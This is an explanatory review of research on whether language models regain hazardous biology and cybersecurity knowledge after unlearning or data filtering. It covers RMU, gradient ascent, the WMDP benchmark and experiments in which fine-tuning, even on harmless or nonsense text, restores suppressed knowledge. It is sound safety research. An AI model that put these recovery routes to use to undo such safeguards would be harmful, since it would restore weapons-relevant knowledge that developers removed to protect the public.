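# Do language models regain hazardous knowledge after unlearning or data filtering?

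## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a language model?

Language models learn from text that includes subjects their developers would rather keep out of the models' answers, such as how to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The most common safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Developers can instead try to remove the knowledge, either by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows it (unlearning) or by taking text on the subject out of the training data before training starts (data filtering). With either approach, the knowledge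 may come back.

### How a model stores a fact

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers successively turn the tokens so far into lists of numbers, called activations or representations, and it uses the last of these to compute a probability for every possible next token. It generates an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

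In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the network learns is stored somewhere in the weights, and there is no list of facts that an engineer could open and edit.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a relatively small amount of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so many people who could never pretrain a large model can afford to fine-tune one.

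A prompt is the text a user gives a trained model. It changes the model's answer but not its weights. Models can learn a new task or fact from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. The effect lasts only while the text is in the prompt.

A model's weights can also encode a fact that doesn't appear in its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models of seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored the candidates in two ways, using probabilities from the model's output and a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the internal activations. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one correct answer and one wrong, in which the correct answer scored higher. The activations held more knowledge than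 the output in all three models, by 40% on average, with a range of 14% to 57%. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. None of these models had undergone unlearning. If ordinary models already fail to output this much of what they encode, a wrong answer after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

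### Unlearning

Unlearning began as a privacy tool. When a person withdraws their data, the developer has to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on that data. The strict form, exact unlearning, requires the result to be statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Hazardous knowledge is a vaguer target. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues point out in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that the developer here wants to remove information regardless of which documents it came from, and need not be able to identify those documents.

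So the developer works from two samples of text, a forget set that the model is meant to lose and a retain set that it is meant to keep. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used research papers as the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They had also collected a retain set of harmless biology text, but their method worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. They attributed this to relearning, since closely related text risked teaching the model again what it was supposed to lose.

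Each step of unlearning takes a batch from both sets, computes a loss on each (a number that training tries to make small), adds the two and adjusts the weights to bring the sum down:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour on the retain set. $\alpha$ controls how strongly training penalizes that drift. If it is too low, the model loses far more than the targeted knowledge, and if it is too high, the model hardly changes.

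Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts among the most widely adopted, simply runs ordinary training backwards. Pretraining raises the probability of each next token, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

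where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Suppose the forget set contains an invented biography in which the father is a florist and the mother a game developer. After enough steps "florist" becomes an improbable continuation of "the father was a". The logarithm of a probability has no floor, though, so the loss can keep falling, and the weights can keep moving, long after the model has stopped giving the right answer. A retain term has to hold the rest of the model together. (When that term is ordinary training on the retain set, the combination goes by the name of gradient difference.) Notice too that the loss looks only at the output. Any change of weights that makes "florist" improbable will satisfy it, including one that leaves the association intact in the earlier layers and blocks it near the exit.

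Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works on the inside of the model instead. They pick one layer, usually an early one, and draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ that stays fixed throughout. The forget loss is the squared distance between the layer's activations on forget-set text, $M_\theta(t)$ for each token $t$, and a long vector pointing in that direction:

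$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}} \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

The constant $c$ sets the length of the vector and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The retain loss has the same form, except that its target is the original model's activations on the retain-set text. Training therefore makes the activations on hazardous text larger and moves them all towards the same random vector, so the later layers can extract little information from them. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates the consequence with the florist and the game developer. If every representation reaches the random vector, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model must give the same answer to both questions or answer neither.

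RMU changes the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues themselves conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and I think that is the right concern to keep in mind when reading the rest of the evidence.

### Data filtering

In data filtering, the developer labels the training data, removes material on the unwanted subject and trains the model on the rest. To measure the filter's effect, researchers compare this model with an unfiltered baseline, a model trained in the same way on the full data. Shumailov and colleagues observe that no unlearning method could improve on a model that never saw the material. In practice, how close filtering comes to this depends on how much of the material the developer finds.

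Data filtering usually removes whole documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents flagged by keyword lists and a classifier, then trained models from scratch on the rest. But if a long, harmless article contains two sentences on a hazardous subject, the developer must either lose the article or keep the sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments of French in English documents.

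They therefore filter single tokens, using either loss masking or removal. Loss masking leaves the unwanted tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked words from seeing them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology in models of 521 million parameters. Token filtering damaged the prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology.

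According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. Outsiders can seldom tell how much filtering they do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of publicly downloadable models and found only three with at least a paragraph on this filtering. Some of those paragraphs dealt mainly with later stages of training.

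### WMDP and the use of stand-in knowledge

Researchers need to test whether either method has removed the knowledge. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI led the consortium of academics and technical consultants that wrote it, at a cost of more than $200,000. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

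None of the questions asks for a real weapon recipe. Publishing dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so the writers chose knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team discarded whatever its specialists flagged as sensitive. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any measurable dangerous ability.

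A stand-in is useful only if it moves together with the real thing. Li and colleagues had withdrawn 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they kept these as a private check. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. That is encouraging, though it is one small model and one method. The test is also lopsided by design: a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, while a high score does not make it dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together. (Multiple-choice tests have further flaws, among them that a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the options.)

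RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, lowered the same model's biology score only to 59.5% but its MMLU score to 44.7%. RMU also removed ordinary textbook knowledge. The model's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what random guessing would score.

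### Three ways back

Shumailov and colleagues use a harmless example to illustrate how removed knowledge can return. A hypothetical model has six simple concepts: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and a big, striped thing that gallops is a zebra. To stop the model from reasoning about tigers, the developer removes the tiger concept completely, but "big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras.

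After a model's knowledge of tigers has been removed, fine-tuning it on a few pages about tigers can make it answer questions about them again. This is called relearning. The knowledge may have still been in the weights, and fine-tuning made it accessible again, or it may have been absent, and the model learned it anew. If fine-tuning on an article about lions restored the answers, that would be benign relearning, which is relearning from harmless text that does not contain the removed facts.

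A model can also regain knowledge about tigers from its prompt. If a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, or a search tool fetches an encyclopedia entry, the model can reason about tigers for as long as that text is in its context. This is called in-context recovery. Even exact unlearning does not prevent it, because it does not depend on changing the weights.

Finally, the model may re-derive the concept of a tiger without being given a definition. For example, a user might describe large cat tracks and a tuft of striped hair on a fence, and ask what sort of animal came by. A model that has kept "cat", "big" and "striped" can combine them to work out the animal, though it is unlikely to arrive at the word "tiger". The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" too, but the model would then do badly on questions about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues add that it is often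 hard to foresee which conclusions harmless knowledge will support. They argue from examples and report no measurements, so experiments are needed to find out how easily real models do any of this.

### Who holds the weights

How much each of these routes matters depends on who controls the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and give users access through a website or a programming interface. Users can then fine-tune the model only if the company sells that service, and the company can run unlearning again before anyone uses the result. Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model for this reason. The company can also screen prompts and answers, close accounts, or give the full model to vetted researchers and an unlearned one to everyone else. In-context recovery and re-derivation are harder for such a company to prevent, because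 supplying text and asking for reasoning are ordinary uses of a model. The company has to rely on its filters and monitoring to catch them.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. The company also can't see what people do with the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that users can trivially disable filters around the model. All three routes are then open to anyone with the hardware, and the only safeguards left are those in the weights. How well these protect the model depends on their tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning or other change to the weights they withstand.

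Hardware is a real limit for now. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from those models. Far more people can run and fine-tune smaller models. The researchers above ran their experiments on models of this size, mostly below ten billion parameters.

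## How can a test tell hidden knowledge from knowledge learned anew?

If an unlearned model does well on a biology test again after fine-tuning on biology papers, the score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the weights or came from the papers. The difference affects the risk, because hidden knowledge may return after fine-tuning on harmless text, but if the knowledge is gone, an attacker has to find the dangerous material first.

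The speed of recovery alone does not show whether knowledge was hidden or learned anew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a count of fine-tuning steps lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps the model would have needed to learn the same facts from scratch. Some safeguards also slow fine-tuning, which can make hidden knowledge look absent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the more general point that accuracy and loss can improve with more data whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or teaches a new one.

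### Splitting the facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949 (it was 1948). If unlearning really removed the answer, the weights would look the same in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from random variation in training. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

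$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

They estimate this quantity with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
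2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Unlearn both groups.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

If the facts in V are gone, fine-tuning on T can't supply them, and accuracy on V should stay close to guessing. But if unlearning only made the model stop giving such answers, fine-tuning on T can reverse that and bring back the answers in V too. Roger's post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, explains that fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer again.

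Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with four datasets. The first paired events of the twentieth century with their years. The second used categories of MMLU that share little information. For the third, they cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by dropping those that require a skill and those that closely resemble another question. The fourth paired made-up people with random birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning. For each dataset, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others.

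They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained knowledge. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the later fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions, since a method should remove the fact and not one way of phrasing it. They then tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and kept the one that recovered most. Their measure is

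$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T}}.$$

In an invented example, a model knows many of 1,000 independent facts, and researchers put 800 in T and 200 in V. On four-option questions about V, the original model gets 160 right. After unlearning, it gets 56, close to the 50 expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on T raises the unlearned model's score to 144 and the original model's to 164, so the recovery rate is 144/164, or 88%. A third model, which never saw any of the facts, gets only 52 right after fine-tuning on T. Learning the facts in T therefore cannot explain the unlearned model's jump to 144, and most of the facts in V must still have been in its weights. A model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 30% here (50/164), because the formula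 doesn't subtract correct guesses.

In the real experiments, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets of knowledge from pretraining. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back much of the forgotten material. The need to keep the model useful therefore does not explain why unlearning failed to remove the knowledge.

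On the made-up birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, which is not far above what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to unlearn. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Although Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset, their result suggests that these studies can make a method look more thorough than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

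### Where the test can mislead

The test works only if the facts are independent, so that learning those in T doesn't help a model guess those in V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by taking a model that had never seen any of them and fine-tuning it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that version fine-tuning brought the information back after unlearning. Once they removed the duplicates, fine-tuning left most of it unrecovered for two of the three unlearning methods.

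Other datasets fail the check. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these people. They attributed the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset. The same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

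The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on T might leave V hidden. To probe this weakness, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by adjusting only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. They also trained it to keep other birthdays, which pushed unlearning towards hiding particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after fine-tuning on T. This suggests the test can find knowledge hidden this way, though the hiding was artificial.

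Newer unlearning methods make a low score after fine-tuning harder to interpret. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the split-facts test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6%. RMU lowered accuracy to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 54.6%. With the best combination of methods they tried, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and rose only to 31.6% after fine-tuning. Their approach concentrates the changes in directions along which the model's activations normally vary little, because their analysis predicts that fine-tuning reverses changes there very slowly. The low score could therefore mean that the knowledge is gone or that recovering it takes more fine-tuning than the test provides. They argue that even unlimited fine-tuning would not reliably reverse these changes, but their argument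 uses a simplified, linear model of training.

A model can also pass a relearning test because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone WMDP unlearning. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points. Versions whose general behaviour had changed heavily regained little, because they had stopped working properly. A claim that a model resists relearning therefore also needs a test of the model's general ability.

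Finally, the method works for separate facts but not for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which is hard to split into two halves that share no information.

### A model that never had the data

A more direct control is to train a second model from scratch without the unwanted material, then give it the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. Anything the second model gains is newly learned. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, the difference comes from knowledge still in its weights. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), found that accuracy on the forget set recovered in networks treated with a wide variety of unlearning methods but stayed at 50% in a network retrained without that set.

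Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this control to show that a model can retain knowledge its outputs don't reveal. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. The unlearning would have looked successful in a test of outputs on such text. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The fast recovery therefore came from the weights left over from the Korean training.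 They found the same pattern in arithmetic experiments where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

The control can also expose unlearning that goes too far. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a retrained one on TOFU, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Methods designed to restore the output of a model without the data had a divergence of about 0.1. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat forget-set answers as undesirable, had divergences of 0.7 to 1.2. These models did worse on the forgotten material than a model that never learned it. Given Lee and colleagues' result, however, a small divergence doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

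This control is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,632 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), or five days on 128 chips, to train a single model of 6.9 billion parameters. Their contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. One of their fine-tuning attacks took 17 hours on two chips, roughly 1/460 of the chip time needed to train that model. The models were also modest, trained only until they answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. For a leading model, the control would cost about as much as the model itself. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models. Most studies therefore use indirect measures.

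Invented facts make it easy to find a control, because any model released before they were invented cannot have learned them. But a model has to learn these facts by fine-tuning, and the birthday experiment suggests that unlearning removes facts learned this way more easily than facts learned in pretraining.

### Right answers without the knowledge

Both kinds of test depend on a score, and a multiple-choice score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, against 25% for random guessing. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

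All three models picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed these, leaving a "robust" set of 868. They probably lost some good questions, since a model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question.

They also made a version without visible options. The model sees only the question, and the researchers separately compute the probability it gives each of the four answers, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The other 197 make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers.

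The corrections lowered scores substantially. The unfiltered baseline scored 52.8% on the full set, 43.2% on the robust set and 36.3% without visible options. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4%, 64.6% and 46.3%. Its margin over guessing fell by more than half between the full set and the version where it had no visible options to compare.

Higher scores can also come from shortcuts in the test rather than relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents that another language model had deliberately filled with errors, hoping to make them more ignorant, but scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biological language, and so better at exploiting patterns in the answer options. They also tested whether a filtered model scores badly only because it has seen too few multiple-choice questions. Extra training on about 99,000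 multiple-choice documents raised both the unfiltered baseline and a filtered model by about two percentage points on the robust set, so unfamiliarity with the format explained little of the gap between them.

Whether a model appears to recover knowledge can also depend on how the test scores its answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. The models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but they recovered much less consistently when scored by the probabilities of the answers' text, especially after unlearning with NPO.

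*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, altered the activations of two unlearned models to recover lost answers, then checked whether the models' written reasoning supported those answers. It did so for only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers. The figure was only 60% to 63% even for answers that had been right all along, so much of the faulty reasoning came from the unlearned models themselves. In another experiment, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised a model's WMDP biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%. Its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the fine-tuning may simply have repaired general damage to the model.

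### Accuracy, loss and tokens

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it is coarse. A small model may score at the level of guessing whether or not it has learned anything about the subject. Rathi and Radford ran into this with their smaller models, and measured the loss on held-out medical text instead, meaning text that the model had not trained on:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

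Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens is about 14%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%. Loss can change even when every multiple-choice answer stays the same, and a model can't lower it by exploiting the answer options. But because loss is an average over all the tokens, it can fall when a model learns the style and vocabulary of medical papers without the facts an attacker would want. Rathi and Radford add that it may make loss masking look better than it is, since that method acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. They therefore tested their largest models with medical questions as well.

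Accuracy and loss describe a model at only one moment. To measure how well a safeguard lasts, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text and counted the tokens it took to match the unfiltered baseline's loss, using whichever learning rate got there fastest. This count can reverse a ranking based on initial loss. The model treated with RMU started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, which would have made it look the least knowledgeable, but it caught up with the baseline in fewer tokens than they did.

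This is the most useful of the three measures for anyone worried about misuse, because it most closely reflects the resources an attacker would need. The count still depends on the quality of the text. A count for one model is also weak evidence of whether the knowledge was hidden, so it has to be compared with the count for a model that never had the knowledge.

Another approach measures how much information fine-tuning put into the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* adds up the model's loss on each piece of training data as it arrives, then subtracts the finished model's loss on the same data. The difference estimates how much predictive information the weights absorbed. A large gain in ability from little absorbed information would suggest that the knowledge was already there, and the paper uses toy models to work out when this inference is safe. Feng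 and colleagues similarly recommend that unlearning tests have a fixed "injection budget" that limits how much new information a tester may introduce, though they concede that their ways of counting that information are rough.

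## How much fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back?

In most experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, even when the fine-tuning text didn't contain the removed facts. Researchers disagree about which harmless text restores the most knowledge, and why. Some newer unlearning methods have resisted fine-tuning better, but mostly in tests run by their developers.

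### The first experiments

In the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues used an early version of their unlearning method to suppress cybersecurity knowledge in Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. After they fine-tuned the model on a cybersecurity corpus until the loss levelled off, its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. It is unclear whether the knowledge was still stored after unlearning, because they describe the fine-tuning text as the retain set in one place and the forget set in another. The forget set could have taught the model the material again, but the retain set covered subjects such as databases and operating systems and would have supplied little of it.

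They got a more encouraging result when they trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer from the activations of two other unlearned models. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger's split-facts test later recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, so a classifier's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

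Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested for benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They suppressed WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B with gradient ascent and four other methods. For the fine-tuning text, they picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10.

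In one case, gradient ascent left a model with an average score of 1.27, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.2. Zephyr scored 5.92 before any unlearning. A version of the experiment that used less compute unlearned Zephyr with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small number of added weights. Three unlearning methods lowered its score to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

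These grades measure how well an answer addresses the question, and the unlearned models often produced broken text, so part of the rise may be recovered fluency rather than recovered facts. The team's tests with names are easier to interpret, because an answer either contains the name or doesn't. They trained Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The unlearned model had answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After fine-tuning, it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

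This kind of recovery worked in more than 70% of attempts when unlearning had been light, both here and with TOFU's invented authors. Recovery became harder the longer unlearning had run. On TOFU, the success rate also fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning easily restored the multiple-choice answers of a model unlearned with RMU, especially when Hu and colleagues knew which layer RMU had altered, but they could not get the model to complete sentences again.

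*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that fine-tuning on even less text, just ten unrelated examples, recovered most of the hazardous capabilities in models unlearned with RMU.

### Why harmless text can be enough

Hu and colleagues suspected that lowering the probability of each token leaves the associations between different parts of a text in place, and they built a toy experiment to find out. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. After some earlier text $x$, the probability of the pair is

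$$p(\text{Anthony Mark} \mid x) = p(\text{Anthony} \mid x) \times p(\text{Mark} \mid x, \text{Anthony}).$$

Unlearning had lowered both factors. The model was then fine-tuned on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". This training directly rewards only the first factor, but the second rose too. The lists could not have taught the model that Mark follows Anthony, so the association must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

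Recovery depended on how strong the association had been. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps of fine-tuning, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When the pair had appeared three times, the rate after 17 steps was 23%, and when it had appeared once, the association never recovered. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, facts repeated in many training documents will be easier to bring back than facts that appeared rarely.

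Recovery also depended on the fine-tuning text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. Lists of women's names restored it in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%. The lists of women's names resemble the forgotten lists in both subject and form (one name after another), and the experiment doesn't show which resemblance helped.

### Related topics or similar sentences?

BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), supports the view that topic matters most. For each of three unlearning tests, they prepared harmless text that was closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the test's topic. For WMDP, these texts were, respectively, the background material from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, general college biology, and 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" filler text. The second test covered Harry Potter. The third, RWKU, covered 200 famous people. Its closely related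 text was about other celebrities and films, and its loosely related text was about car brands.

They measured recovery by comparing each answer with the one the model gave before unlearning. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. These are the results after gradient ascent:

| Test | Unlearned | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Lorem ipsum |
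|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two rows fit the topic explanation well, but the third does not. Text about cars restored answers about celebrities almost as well as text about other celebrities, and slightly better after unlearning with NPO. Hu, Kale and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved the score in every case, but fine-tuning on Lorem ipsum lowered the celebrity score for all three unlearning methods.

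Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the comparison. BLUR's texts differ in length, and each model was trained on its text once, so models with longer texts got more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when the researchers stopped. Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every text within each test (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for the famous people) and recorded the best score along the way. Most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even Lorem ipsum did about as well as the other two texts. Taking the best of many scores favours texts whose results fluctuate, but the rerun still removes much of the support for ranking texts by topic.

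Their own explanation is sentence form, or syntactic similarity. They measured it by counting the single-character edits $d(s_1, s_2)$ that turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of a sentence, and identical sentences score 1. To separate a question's form from its topic, they took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned TOFU's biographies of invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of those authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. The first fine-tuning set contained questions about other facts, such as genre or awards, for the same authors. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

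In one comparison, fine-tuning on questions about the ten unlearned authors brought back none of their names in 47 steps, even though that set contained the names, in sentences such as one saying where an author was born. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' names brought back 20% of the unlearned names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. The same pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had never learned about the ten authors. It produced none of their names with either set, so the fine-tuning text did not supply the answers.

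The invented authors allow a clean experiment, but hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining. A second experiment came closer to that case by using what Llama 2 7B had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. Fine-tuning on related text restored little of this knowledge, even though the text fully or partly answered five of the ten test questions. Fine-tuning on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is, sometimes restored scores to the original level or above.

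Their experiment on the WMDP forget set is less convincing. They took a few paragraphs from a review of an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure and replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that the enzyme "cleaves the meadow lattice into the potent thunder sextile". About 24 steps of fine-tuning on this text restored almost all of Zephyr's performance on five questions about the original. Nonsense questions modelled on the test questions restored much less. But the rewritten paragraphs were closer to the forgotten ones in topic as well as form, because they still named the enzyme and kept much of the surrounding scientific wording, while the nonsense questions were about music and stars.

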